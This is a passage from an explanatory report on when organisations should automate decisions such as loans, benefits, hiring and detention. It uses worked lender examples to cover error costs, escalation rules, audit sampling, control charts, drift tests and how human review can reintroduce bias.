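| Officers' errors | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Machine's errors | 360 | 140 | 500 |

Automation would prevent 300 errors overall but add 60 in group B. The condition rules it out because group A would gain while group B would be worse off. The lender could still get most of the benefit by improving the model for group B, or by having officers decide the kinds of file on which the model does worst.

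### What an error costs

A cost comparison combines several of these criteria. Let *m* and *h* be the machine's and the officers' error rates, *C* the average cost of an error, *q* the cost of quality control per case, and *w* the cost of an officer's labour per case. Automation is cheaper when

*mC* + *q* < *hC* + *w*.

Suppose the lender's officers cost $36 an hour and spend ten minutes on a file, so each case costs $6 in labor. The officers are wrong in 5% of cases and the machine in 6%. An error costs the lender $300 on average, and quality control costs $1 a case.

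| Monthly cost for 10,000 applications | Machine alone | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 600 × $300 = $180,000 | 500 × $300 = $150,000 |
| Quality control or labour | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| Total | $190,000 | $210,000 |

The lender should automate, even though the machine makes more mistakes than the officers. Automation saves $5 a case in labour and adds one error per hundred cases, so it is cheaper as long as the average error costs less than $500. High stakes are a reason to use people only where people are better at avoiding expensive mistakes. If the machine made fewer errors than the officers, expensive errors would strengthen the case for automation.

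If one of the machine's 600 errors each month is a loan to an identity thief that the officers would have caught, and it costs $30,000 instead of $300, the machine's monthly total rises to $219,700 and the officers become the cheaper choice. The lender could easily overlook this error, because a random audit of 200 of the 10,000 decisions has only a 2% chance of including that loan.

The answer also depends on whose costs count. A wrongly refused applicant may have to borrow elsewhere at a much higher rate, and the lender doesn't bear that cost. If the average error also costs applicants $400, the full cost per error is $700, and the totals become $430,000 for the machine and $410,000 for the officers. Automating would still save the lender money, but it would cost the lender and its applicants $20,000 more overall.

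Building the model costs money too. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) argues that good accuracy may be fairly cheap while near-perfect accuracy is disproportionately expensive. Firms therefore often do best to automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. The paper applies its model to 420 US tasks that involve computer vision. For individual firms, automation made economic sense for about 11% of the pay for this work, and most of the saving came from partial automation.

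Li and colleagues estimate that the share rises sharply when many firms use one system. A model that costs the lender $600,000 a year to build and maintain adds $5 to each of its 120,000 applications, more than the $2 per application that automation saved. If a supplier spread the same cost over 100 such lenders, the model would add 5 cents per application.

Some loans are too small to justify paying an officer to review them. If a loan would earn a bank $5 and a review costs $6, the review makes the loan unprofitable, so the borrower gets an automated decision or no loan. MyBank, which the Chinese company Alibaba created in 2015, has no loan officers or human risk analysts, and its risk models use more than 100,000 variables, according to a commentary in Fortune (2024).

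### Automating only some of the cases

The comparison so far treats all 10,000 applications alike. A lender can instead automate the cases the machine handles well and pass the doubtful ones to a person, which is called escalation.

C. K. Chow published the basic rule for when a machine should decline to answer in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) assigns a penalty of 1 to an error and a penalty of *c*, which is less than one half, to declining. The machine should answer only if its most likely answer has a probability above 1 − *c*. Otherwise, the expected penalty for an error is at least as high as the penalty for declining. If *c* is 0.2 and the question is whether a payslip is genuine, the machine answers "yes" above 80%, answers "no" below 20%, and escalates anything in between. It doesn't need an exact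 probability outside that range, since 88% and 96% both lead to "yes".

At the lender, an officer's review costs $6 and an error $300, so *c* is 6/300, or 0.02. Under Chow's rule, the system would escalate every case with more than a 2% chance of error. But this treats the officer as infallible. If officers also make mistakes, escalation is worthwhile only when

machine's chance of error − officer's chance of error > *w*/*C*.

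Suppose the machine has a 10% chance of error in a case, for an expected loss of $30. If officers are wrong in 5% of such cases, escalation costs $21 ($6 for their time and $15 for their expected errors), which saves $9. If they are wrong in 9%, escalation costs $33, so the lender should let the machine decide.

The officers' overall record doesn't show which of these applies, because the files that are hard for the machine may also be hard for people, as in Sele and Chugunova's experiment. Rereading a file also can't resolve some uncertainties, such as whether the applicant will lose their job next year.

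Learning-to-defer methods deal with this by modelling the person's performance as well as the machine's, as *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) explains. Mou and Wynn (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, object that most of these methods treat a person's reliability as fixed, although it changes with fatigue and cognitive biases. Their method uses each expert's recent results to decide which cases to escalate.

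Escalation also depends on reliable probability estimates. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reviews research that found Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimates are badly off. If a model reports a 1% chance of error on cases where it is actually wrong 10% of the time, it will decide all of them itself instead of escalating any.

#### How much the division gains

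*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) tested dividing work between doctors and an algorithm, using photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors check for damage from diabetes. Doctors made errors on about 5.5% of the photographs and the algorithm on about 4%. Giving some photographs to the algorithm and the rest to doctors cut the error rate to about 3.5%.

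Part of the gain came from the photographs varying in difficulty. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of them and did much worse than its average on a small set. Dividing the work also freed doctors' time, so that several could examine each remaining photograph. Similarly, if the lender's officers hand 6,000 of the 10,000 files to the machine, they have 25 minutes for each of the others instead of ten. Raghu and colleagues point out that the easy cases would be worth automating even if a machine's error counted for far more than a doctor's, because the machine makes hardly any errors on them.

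As AI improves, human judgment can add less to a decision. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), members of the US public judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true after seeing a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o. People did better than the AI when it gave a statement a 33% to 69% chance of being true. When the probability was below or above that range, they would have done better to accept the AI's answer, mainly because they were too sure of their own information.

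The researchers then tested several arrangements on new participants. Automating the confident cases and escalating the rest gave 74.9% accuracy, compared with 72.3% when people decided every case with the AI's help. It also beat full automation by 1.6 percentage points. Showing people the AI's estimate on the escalated cases made almost no difference.

An August 2026 version of the paper estimates what would happen with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and web access.

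| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Share of statements worth escalating | 45.5% | 13.9% |
| Gain over full automation | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |

About 20 escalations yield one more correct answer with GPT-4o, compared with about 35 with Sol. If people instead decided every statement after seeing Sol's estimate, accuracy would fall to 83.0%, below Sol's own. The figures for Sol are predictions, because they combine its answers with the way people had responded to GPT-4o. The participants were amateurs who typically spent less than a minute on a statement, and experts with information of their own might add more.

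Whether to automate a decision fully also depends on how much people know that the machine doesn't. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat the machine's advice as independent evidence even when it draws on the same facts they have seen. If the overlap is large, full automation is best as soon as the machine is better than the person. If the overlap is moderate, the machine must be better by some margin, because below that margin a person with its help does better than either alone.

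An organisation can also set a maximum error rate and automate as much as its evidence allows. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, studied a system in which one AI component answers questions about financial reports and another scores the answers. Experts first judge a set of answers from pilot tasks. The method then statistically tests whether combinations of score threshold and number of attempts keep the error rate below 5%, and looks for the passing combination that releases the most answers without review.

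If a setting's true error rate were 5%, the chance that *n* answers would all be right would be 0.95 to the power *n*, which falls below 5% at 59 answers. So 59 correct answers in a row are enough to approve a single setting with 95% confidence, but if one is wrong, it takes 93 answers. Testing many settings at once requires stronger evidence for each. As the number of expert judgements grew, the share of questions the system answered without review rose from 2.5% to 24.17%, with errors in about 1.2% of those answers. Simpler rules that relied on consistently high scores either exceeded the 5% error limit or automated at most 1.3% of questions.

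Experts still had to handle three quarters of the work. The guarantee also applies only to the released answers as a whole, so a lender using such a method would need to test separately for errors concentrated in one group.

### Objections that accuracy doesn't answer

People may object to an automated decision even if it is more accurate than a human one. A refused applicant may want someone to listen to their explanation, and may find it degrading if nobody does. But applicants often get no hearing when a human decides either, for example when an officer spends ten minutes on a file and never meets them.

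*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) examines possible justifications for a right to have a human make a decision. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* reports that Huq found none of them adequate and proposed a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. *The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) concludes that the European version of the right has failed to ensure accuracy or protect dignity, and calls for other ways to foster human agency.

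Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process. A borrower who was refused a loan could then get a hearing, without an officer having to decide every application. This right is a much weaker safeguard for someone who must wait in jail for the hearing.

The second objection concerns responsibility. If software wrongly ends someone's benefit, no official has chosen to do so. Methnani and colleagues describe an "accountability gap", in which current moral and legal frameworks don't establish who should answer for an autonomous system's actions. They propose holding the people and organisations behind the system responsible, from developers to policymakers, and keeping records that let investigators trace a decision back to them.

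Officials can avoid responsibility too, as in the Kentucky and Detroit cases. One named executive who answers for all 10,000 loan decisions and can suspend the model may be easier to hold to account than ten officers who followed its advice, but the objection still holds if no one has that role.

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice, the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly contrasts predictions based on populations with careful evaluation of one person. A model that uses only data on missed payments treats an applicant who missed three while in hospital like everyone else who missed three. A loan officer can read the hospital's letter and disregard those missed payments.

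But the officer is generalising too, from a belief that people who fall behind because of illness usually recover, and a tired officer may ignore the letter. Unlike the model, though, the officer can respond to a fact that nobody thought to include in the data. Chow's rule doesn't guard against missing facts, because the model may be very confident even when it lacks the decisive one. A lender could let applicants report unusual circumstances and have an officer review those cases, however confident the model is.

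The last objection is about values that are missing from the data labels. Court data show whether a defendant failed to appear, but not how much weight a judge should give to the defendant's children. Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. They therefore criticise the argument that human decisions are so flawed that machines must improve on them.

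A legislature can turn some of these considerations into rules, such as a ban on detaining a sole carer for a minor offence. The public can debate such a rule, whereas a judge's private weighting may go unexamined and may include prejudice. Ryan (2024), in *We're only human after all*, disputes the common assumption that more human control over AI reduces harmful bias. Rules work less well for mercy in circumstances nobody foresaw, and there is still a good argument for having a human decide those cases.

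### Five decisions

The criteria give different answers for different decisions, and sometimes for the favourable and unfavourable outcomes of the same one.

| Decision | Can the organisation undo a mistake? | Does it see its mistakes? | Reasonable use of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a card payment | Usually within minutes | Mostly, if it asks the cardholder | Full |
| Making a small loan | Often, by lending later | Only when it approves | Full, if the lender also tests refusals |
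| Rejecting a job applicant | Rarely, once it fills the job | Rarely | Requirements that software can verify |
| Ending a benefit | Only if payments continue during an appeal | Partly, through appeals | Renewals, but not most terminations |
| Detaining a defendant | No | Only when it releases | Some releases at most |

Deciding whether to approve a card payment meets both Ivanov's criteria and those of Methnani and colleagues. The shop needs an answer in seconds, banks make this decision constantly, and no employee could review it in time. The bank can also text the cardholder to ask whether a blocked payment was genuine, so it learns about wrong refusals as well as wrong approvals.

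Small loans are nearly as suitable, apart from the selective-labels problem. If a lender approved a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse, it could see how many of them repay. This test is affordable because the loans are small.

Having recruiters review every unfavourable hiring decision would save little work when 10,000 people apply for 100 jobs, because they would still have 9,900 rejections to review. An employer can more safely automate the rejection of applicants who lack a licence the job requires, provided the software reads the documents reliably. Rejecting people on a predicted score is harder to justify, since even the AI's scores in Avery and colleagues' experiment predicted later success only weakly.

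Ending a benefit by mistake can leave a family without money for food or rent, while continuing one by mistake usually costs the agency a few payments. The agency can therefore automate renewals and have an official decide terminations. The official needs enough time to examine each case. AUSPUBLAW (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for AI to draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence, and for a human referee to review and sign each one. The aim was to cut the process from three hours to five minutes. A referee can't read much of a hearing transcript in five minutes, so the review could provide little protection against mistakes.

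Detention fails most of the tests. McKay notes that defendants can lose their jobs after even a few days in jail, and that people in jail are more likely to plead guilty. A judge in Kentucky set bail at $7,500 for a defendant who couldn't pay and who then spent 83 days in jail before trial, which no later correction can undo. Automatic release is easier to defend for low-risk defendants on minor charges, because the court sees who fails to return and judges can't override the decision unevenly, as judges in Kentucky did.

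## How can outputs be checked without a person approving each one?

A lender that lets a model decide small loans on its own still needs to detect the model's errors. It can check samples, totals and unusual cases, which takes far less labour than having officers approve all 10,000 applications a month.

### Why a good test result isn't enough

Before launch, the lender tests its model on past applications, but the results are a good guide to future performance only if new applications are similar and the surrounding software keeps working. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources on how organisations monitor these systems after launch. It describes how incoming data can change or deteriorate, the systems that supply the data can fail, and the relationships a model has learned can stop holding. These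 problems often trigger no software error, so the system keeps returning valid-looking answers while its accuracy or fairness declines.

Drift is a change over time in the cases or their outcomes that makes a model less accurate. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) cites a model that predicted which emergency patients would need a hospital bed. It lost accuracy when COVID-19 changed patients' breathing rates and how they arrived. A model can also be used on people unlike anyone in its test data. If the lender tested its model on salaried employees, the test doesn't show how accurate the model is for couriers paid daily through an app.

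US bank supervisors recommend monitoring models in use as well as testing them beforehand. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that "material model risk can remain" even after rigorous validation.

A software fault can do harm even if the model is sound. Suppose the payroll feed starts recording monthly salaries as annual ones for the 6% of applicants paid through one payroll company. Someone who earns $42,000 a year now appears to earn $3,500, and the model rejects their application. The fault affects 600 applicants a month, about 420 of whom would otherwise have got a loan. If one of ten loan officers made the same mistake, only about 42 people a month would lose a loan. Complaints may be slow to reveal the fault, because each applicant sees only their own refusal and may assume the lender had a good reason.

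### Audit samples

The lender audits a random sample of finished decisions. Experienced staff check each sampled file against a written definition of a serious error, such as using the wrong income. Because every decision has the same chance of review, the error rate in the sample is a fair estimate of the rate in all 10,000 decisions.

A sample with no errors doesn't prove that the system makes none. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, explain how to calculate what it does prove, using small medical trials in which no patient has a side effect. Setting (1 − π)ⁿ, the chance of no error in *n* random decisions, to 5% gives the upper bound on the true error rate π at 95% confidence:

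π = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If reviewers check 300 decisions and find no serious errors, the upper bound on the serious error rate is just under 1%, so the lender could still be making almost 100 serious errors in every 10,000 decisions. If they find one, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

The bound is much weaker for small groups. If a group makes up 4% of applicants, a random sample of 300 contains about 12 of its members. Finding no errors among those 12 only puts the group's error rate below 22%. Even if the model were wrong about a fifth of the group, a sample of 12 would have a 7% chance of containing no errors. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from so little data that a treatment is harmless.

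The solution is to stratify the sample by deciding in advance how many files to draw from each group. The table shows the bounds if reviewers check 300 files and find no errors.

| Files from the small group | Files from everyone else | Bound for the small group | Bound for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (simple random sample) | 288 | 22% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 200 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 150 | 150 | 2.0% | 2.0% |

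The lender would have to check 299 of the small group's files and find no errors to get the upper bound on that group's error rate below 1%, but only 400 people in the group apply each month. It could instead pool samples from three months, if it hasn't changed the model during that time.

To estimate the overall error rate from a stratified sample, reviewers need to weight each group's error rate by its share of applicants. If they find 5 errors in 100 files from the small group and 2 in 200 from everyone else, the raw rate is 7 in 300, or 2.3%. But the small group is only 4% of applicants, so the overall estimate is 0.04 × 5% + 0.96 × 1%, or about 1.2%.

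These calculations assume that reviewers spot every error. If they spot only half, finding none in 300 files puts the true error rate below 2%, not 1%. The lender can measure the share they spot by planting errors. Airports test baggage screeners this way, adding fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable times, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). If the lender plants 20 altered files and its reviewers catch 15, it should divide its upper limit on the error rate by 0.75. The test won't reveal prejudices that the reviewers share with whoever chose the planted errors.

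Errors affecting people outside the sample may go unnoticed, so the EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. The lender could add 50 high-risk cases to each audit, but it should exclude them from the overall rate or weight them accordingly.

### Control charts

If the lender audits 400 decisions every month, the error rate will vary by chance. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, helps staff distinguish this ordinary variation from a real change. It plots each month's error rate with limits on either side of the usual rate *p*:

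*p* ± 3√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With a usual rate of 2% and samples of 400, the square root is 0.007, so the upper limit is 2% plus 2.1%, or 4.1%. A sample usually has about 8 errors, and the alarm goes off at 17 or more. The lower limit is below zero, so this chart can't show an unusually good month.

Feng and colleagues call ordinary variation in a model's performance "common-cause" and an unexpected change in the system "special-cause". Staff who reacted to every bad month would keep adjusting the model in response to ordinary variation. Setting alarm limits three standard deviations from the usual rate makes false alarms rare but delays the detection of real changes.

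| True error rate | Chance that a sample of 400 sets off the alarm |
|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | 0.3% |
| 3% | 10% |
| 4% | 43% |
| 6% | 95% |

If the error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the lender will need more than two monthly samples on average to notice, and a rise to 3% could go unnoticed for most of a year. *Sense and sensibility* describes rules that catch smaller lasting changes by looking for unusually long runs on one side of the average. If each sample is equally likely to be above or below the average, the chance of eight in a row above it is 1 in 256. A cumulative sum chart can also catch these changes by adding up each sample's excess over the usual rate. At a true rate of 3%, each sample has about 4 extra errors, so the total keeps growing even though no single month looks alarming.

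Some useful charts need no reviewers. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring of 17 image-analysis algorithms at Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. The monitoring included weekly charts of how many scans each algorithm processed, and for two of them the count fell to zero. In one case, someone had changed the text description attached to a type of scan, so the routing software no longer recognised it. In the other, a change to the technical systems had cut the algorithm off, and the clinic retired it because a suitable alternative was already in use.

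Mayo's experience shows why a lender should count decisions as well as check their accuracy, since an audit of finished decisions would miss applications that the system failed to process. Mayo's process was not fully automated, however, because people still reviewed the algorithms' outputs.

### Drift tests

A chart of error rates works best when the lender learns quickly whether a decision was right. Auditors can spot a wrong income figure within days, but a default may not happen for a year. *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* describes control charts as unsuitable for screening because the true outcome is also known late. It instead compares the distribution of the tool's results with a known reference distribution.

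The lender can do the same with applicants' incomes, debts and estimated risks. It stores the values from its original test, then compares them with each new batch. Mayo Clinic uses a standard method for this, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each income level, the method compares the share of applicants at or below that level in the two sets, then takes the largest gap. If 40% of applicants earned $30,000 or less in the test data and 52% do now, the gap is at least 12 percentage points.

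With 10,000 applicants in each set, even a 2-point gap is statistically significant, so the test would repeatedly flag changes too small to matter. The lender also needs to decide how large a gap is worth investigating.

Input checks can catch a problem like the payroll fault much faster than outcome checks can. Suppose 1% of applicants normally report an income below $10,000, and the lender approves 70% of applications.

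| Check | Effect of the fault | When the alarm would probably sound |
|---|---|---|
| Daily share of incomes below $10,000 | Rises from 1% to about 7%, above the limit of 2.6% | First day |
| Weekly approval rate | Falls from 70% to 65.8%, below the limit of 67.2% | End of the first week |
| Monthly audit of 400 decisions | About 25 errors instead of 8, above the limit of 16 | End of the month |
| Repayment records | None, because the refused applicants have no loans | Never |

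Drift doesn't always mean that a model has become less accurate. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* followed a tool that predicts the results of blood cultures, which test for infection in the blood. The share of patients admitted to hospital moved outside its control limits, but the tool's accuracy stayed within them. A lender that retrained its model after every drift alarm could replace a model that was still accurate.

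A model can also fail when its inputs look normal. If a large local employer is about to close, applicants may report the same incomes as last year but be much more likely to default. Feng and colleagues discuss methods that refit the model on recent outcomes and test whether the refitted model differs from the original. The lender can't do this until it sees whether borrowers repay, although missed first payments could give it an early warning.

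Drift tests compare whole batches, but a similar calculation can pick out a single odd case. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* measures how far each medical scan is from the average training image, and flags the scan if that distance is more than three standard deviations from the usual one. The lender could flag unusual applications in the same way and send them to an officer before deciding them.

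### Escalation in operation

Escalation by confidence, as in Chow's rule, sends a case to a person when the model's confidence is low. It wouldn't catch the payroll fault, because a recorded income of $3,500 raises the model's confidence in a refusal. The lender would need a separate rule, such as escalating any application whose recorded income doesn't match the payslip. The EDPS warns that a system might not hand over unusual cases, even when it detects high uncertainty, unless its designers have built in a way to do it.

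*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows how much the result can depend on technical details. The study used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions put to UK prime ministers into 21 policy topics, as a public body might do to summarise people's concerns. It compared eight reasonable setups, such as giving the model examples or asking it to reason before answering. Each answer came with a score, and the rule was to send any that scored below 0.99 to a human reviewer.

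The share sent to reviewers ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%, although the eight set-ups were about equally accurate. The table compares two of them, counting an answer as accurate if it matches the topic human coders chose.

| Set-up | Sent to a reviewer | Accuracy of all answers | Accuracy of answers not sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, with examples | 36.0% | 69.6% | 83.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning first | 0.9% | 68.5% | 68.7% |

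In the default set-up, the rule sent reviewers about two thirds of the answers that didn't match the human coding. When the model reasoned first, the same rule sent them almost none, so a public body using it would have reviewed very little despite having a review policy.

This may have happened because, when the model reasoned first, the software read the score before the final answer, so the result doesn't show that reasoning makes a model overconfident. The study also involved no human reviewers, and its task was sorting text rather than making decisions about people. But a lender could easily make the same mistake with its own scores, and checking the model's overall accuracy would not reveal it.

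Agreement between several versions of a model isn't a safe reason to skip review either. On 191 questions, all eight set-ups gave the same answer but the human coders gave a different one. Yorke also found that counting only the questions on which the set-ups agreed raised the default set-up's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0%, though none of its answers had changed. A lender that reports accuracy only for the cases its model decides alone should therefore also report how many cases it escalated. It should also audit a random sample of the confident decisions, since many errors there would show that the confidence scores don't identify the doubtful cases.

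### Changing only the applicant's group

A paired test, also called a counterfactual test, checks whether a protected attribute, such as race or sex, changed a particular decision. It runs the same application twice with only that attribute changed, so if the answer changes, the attribute made the difference. Samples and charts can't show this, though they can show that one group gets more refusals.

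*Unbiasing on the Fly* (Mamman, Basri and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this for every live decision. Software would try different combinations of the protected attributes, and if any of them changed the outcome, a reviewer would see both versions and make the final decision. The design still needs testing, and the flagged decisions would no longer be fully automated.

A model that doesn't use a protected field, such as race or gender, will always pass this test, because changing that field can't change its output. The lending platform that Coots and colleagues audited used neither race nor gender, so it would have passed despite charging women more than their risk justified. To find subtler problems, the tester must also change proxies such as neighbourhood, and someone has to decide which facts count as proxies.

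#### Finding the harmed candidates

Paired tests can also help an employer decide which finished decisions to review. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tested this on 14,653 US census records, treating each person as a job candidate and an income above $50,000 as passing the screening. The scoring model's inputs included sex, race and whether the person was over 40. For each record, the software:

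1. scored the candidate using the original details;
2. changed the protected attributes to a standard set meant to represent the advantaged groups, leaving education, working hours and type of employment the same;
3. scored the candidate again and recorded the difference.

A candidate counted as harmed if the model rejected them the first time but passed them the second. About 130 people, or 0.9%, were harmed. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest score differences finds 55% of them. Reviewing 5% at random finds only 6%, as does reviewing 5% chosen from disadvantaged groups. The gain shrinks with further review, and finding 80% of the harmed candidates requires reviewing 34% of all decisions.

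The remaining candidates are harder to find because the size of the difference doesn't reliably show whether it affected the outcome. A candidate who was already 40 points below the cut-off would be rejected with or without losing another 20, but someone near the cut-off can miss out on an interview by losing 2. The software has already identified which rejections would change, so an employer could send those 0.9% of decisions directly to reviewers.

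The method saves a lot of reviewing, but the figures measure its success against its own definition of harm, so they don't show that it would find 55% of the people a real employer had discriminated against. Barach trained the scoring model on census data and gave it protected attributes that many real hiring systems would not have. The method also can't detect proxies that nobody has listed.

Correcting the flagged decisions raised women's pass rate from 8% of men's to 45%, still well short of the 80% that US regulators use as a rough test. Men and women in the data also differ in education and working hours, which the correction didn't change. A paired test can't show whether an employer should count education and hours as fair qualifications, because that is a matter of judgement.

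### Approving some applicants at random

Checking only the most suspicious cases can give an organisation a false picture. Insurers usually investigate the claims that their models rate as most likely to be fraudulent, but *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) argues that an insurer that never looks at other claims may learn the wrong signs of fraud. The paper recommends some random selection, for example by choosing claims with a probability proportional to their scores. If an insurer can investigate only one of ten claims, and one has a score of 40%, another has 20% and the other eight have 5% each, it would choose the top claim 40% of the time.

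Checking outputs is harder for a lender because it only learns whether the applicants it approves repay, a problem called selective labels. Rereading a refused application can't show whether the applicant would have repaid, but the lender can estimate how often such applicants repay by approving a few of them at random.

Suppose the lender's model refuses 3,000 applicants a month, and the lender approves one in 50 of them by lottery. These 60 extra loans go to a random sample of the people the model would refuse. After a year, the lender has made 720 such loans, 120 of them to market traders. The model had put the traders' risk of default at 14%, but only 5 of the 120 default. Their true default rate is therefore below about 9%, with 95% confidence, so the lender can start approving similar traders under its 10% cut-off. If it searches dozens of groups for a good result, it will find some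 by luck, so it should confirm the finding with another batch of loans.

The cost depends on how often these borrowers default. Suppose the lender earns $100 on a $1,000 loan that is repaid and loses $900 on one that defaults, so lending is profitable if the risk of default is below 10%. If 20% of the lottery borrowers default, each loan loses $100 on average (0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $900). The 60 loans would then cost $6,000 a month, or 60 cents for each of the 10,000 applications. The earlier cost comparison allowed $1 a case for quality control, so this would leave 40 cents for everything else.

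*JUBILEE* (2026) measured a similar cost in a simulation of debt collection with a million borrowers per run. Randomising 8% of the decisions reduced the system's expected score by about 0.5%, or roughly $1.40 to $1.70 per decision. The simulation didn't measure the effect on the cash eventually collected, and a real lender's costs could be quite different.

The cost rises quickly if the lender decides every application at random. In the simulations in *Reinforcement Learning in Credit Scoring and Underwriting* (2022), about 27% of borrowers default, and each dollar lent earns 20 cents if the borrower repays and loses 80 cents otherwise, so random approval loses about 7 cents per dollar. But when the pool of applicants was fixed and the system could approve only one per round, a system that always chose the applicant who currently looked best failed to learn the right model. It did much better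 when new applicants kept arriving, because their variety gave it some of the information random choices would provide.

A lender with many new applicants may need to add less randomness to its decisions, but it still won't learn about people it always refuses. *Profitable Bandits* (2018) describes an unavoidable dilemma for lenders between learning from clients and treating them according to their current estimated risk.

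The lottery can also hurt borrowers, because someone who gets a loan through it and can't repay ends up with a debt and a damaged credit record. The lender should keep these loans small and exclude applicants who clearly can't afford the payments, even though it will then learn nothing about those applicants. A court could not justify releasing defendants it considered dangerous just to check its predictions, which is another reason automated detention is harder to control than automated lending.

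### Turning measurement into control

Monitoring controls quality only if someone acts on the results. According to Naveed and colleagues, software now does much of the monitoring and alerting, but people still do much of the investigating and responding. There is also little evidence about how well the whole process works. Of the 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation and only nine evaluated it in live production.

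The lender needs to set a standard before it sees the results, and the right level depends on the decision. Yorke cites a UK government testing framework with an illustrative threshold of more than 80% of sampled outputs being acceptable. That might be enough for a tool that suggests search terms, but at the lender it would allow almost 2,000 unacceptable decisions a month. The lender also needs a standard for each group.

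Somebody must then be responsible for meeting the standard. The Federal Reserve guidance recommends naming the people responsible for each stage of a model's life, including monitoring, and "effective challenge" by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get changes made. A manager whose bonus depends on how many loans are made is a poor choice to judge whether an alarm is serious. The guidance isn't enforceable in itself, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the US regulator of national banks, says the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use such systems.

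A stop rule specifies in advance which results will suspend the system and who can suspend it. For example, the lender could hold all refusals if the audit error rate exceeds 4.1%, or if more than 2.6% of a day's applicants have a recorded income below $10,000. Without one, managers must decide under pressure whether to interrupt a profitable system, and they may prefer to wait for another month's data.

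The lender also needs a way to keep working after it stops the model. It can roll back to the previous version if a recent update caused the problem and the previous version still works. Rollback doesn't help with the payroll fault, because the old model would use the same wrong incomes. It may not help with drift either, since the old model was trained on even older data. In those cases, officers could take over the refusals while the approvals continue automatically. This is possible only if the lender still employs officers, and it would need about three of them to handle 3,000 refusals a month.

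A rule-level correction protects future applicants but doesn't help those already refused. The lender can find them only if it kept each application's data, the model version and the decision. Suppose the payroll feed took eight days to repair, and in that time the model used the wrong income for about 160 applicants. Rerunning their applications with the right income shows that 112 should have got a loan. The lender can then write to all 112 and offer them one, including those who never complained. Some will already have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, and a late approval is worth little to them unless the lender also pays the difference.

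## Can checks be added without bringing human bias back?

Audits, escalation and appeals all bring people back into the lender's decisions. Every check compares a decision with a standard that people wrote, and people usually judge whether the decision meets it. A prejudice that the lender removed from its lending can therefore return through its checks.

Checks can bring human bias back even if nobody overrides a decision. Suppose reviewers audit 400 decisions, 200 from each group, and the model has made 4 real errors in each group. If the reviewers also mark 10 sound approvals in group B as reckless, the audit will show an error rate of 2% for group A and 7% for group B. The lender would then make a fair model stricter with group B, believing it was correcting a fault.

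### How the bias gets back in

The choice of which files to review can introduce bias before a reviewer opens any of them. Suppose the model approves 3,500 applicants in each of two groups, A and B, and officers cancel 3% of the approvals they review from either group. If a rule about unusual addresses sends them 700 approvals from group B and 175 from group A, 21 people in group B lose a loan, compared with about 5 in group A.

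A surname or photograph in the file can also let a reviewer's prejudice affect the decision. A lender can limit the harm by letting reviewers change decisions only in the applicant's favour. But reviewers could still widen a gap between groups by overturning more rejections for one group, much as Kentucky's judges did when they accepted lenient recommendations more often for white defendants.

The bias lasts longest if the lender retrains its model on the reviewers' corrections, because the corrections then become training labels. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* describes something similar at Earnest, a US student lender. Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or committee to approve any exception to its model's recommendations, but in practice, until 2018, underwriters could override both approvals and prices at their discretion.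 For example, they could give better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. The office alleges that Earnest later designed the model for another loan product, at least in part, to replicate decisions from this period.

Earnest denies the allegations. It agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million, according to ABA Banking Journal's *AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025). The settlement document says that some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes, but not that the overrides favoured one race. Its specific claim about race is that one of the model's inputs, the average default rate at the applicant's college, was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants.

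### Changing one decision or changing the rule

Suppose the lender receives 5,000 applications a month from each of two equally creditworthy groups. Its officers used to approve 72% of group A and 68% of group B. The model approves 70% of each, which closes the gap. Reviewers then check the 3,000 refusals and reverse 5% of them, 130 in group A and 20 in group B.

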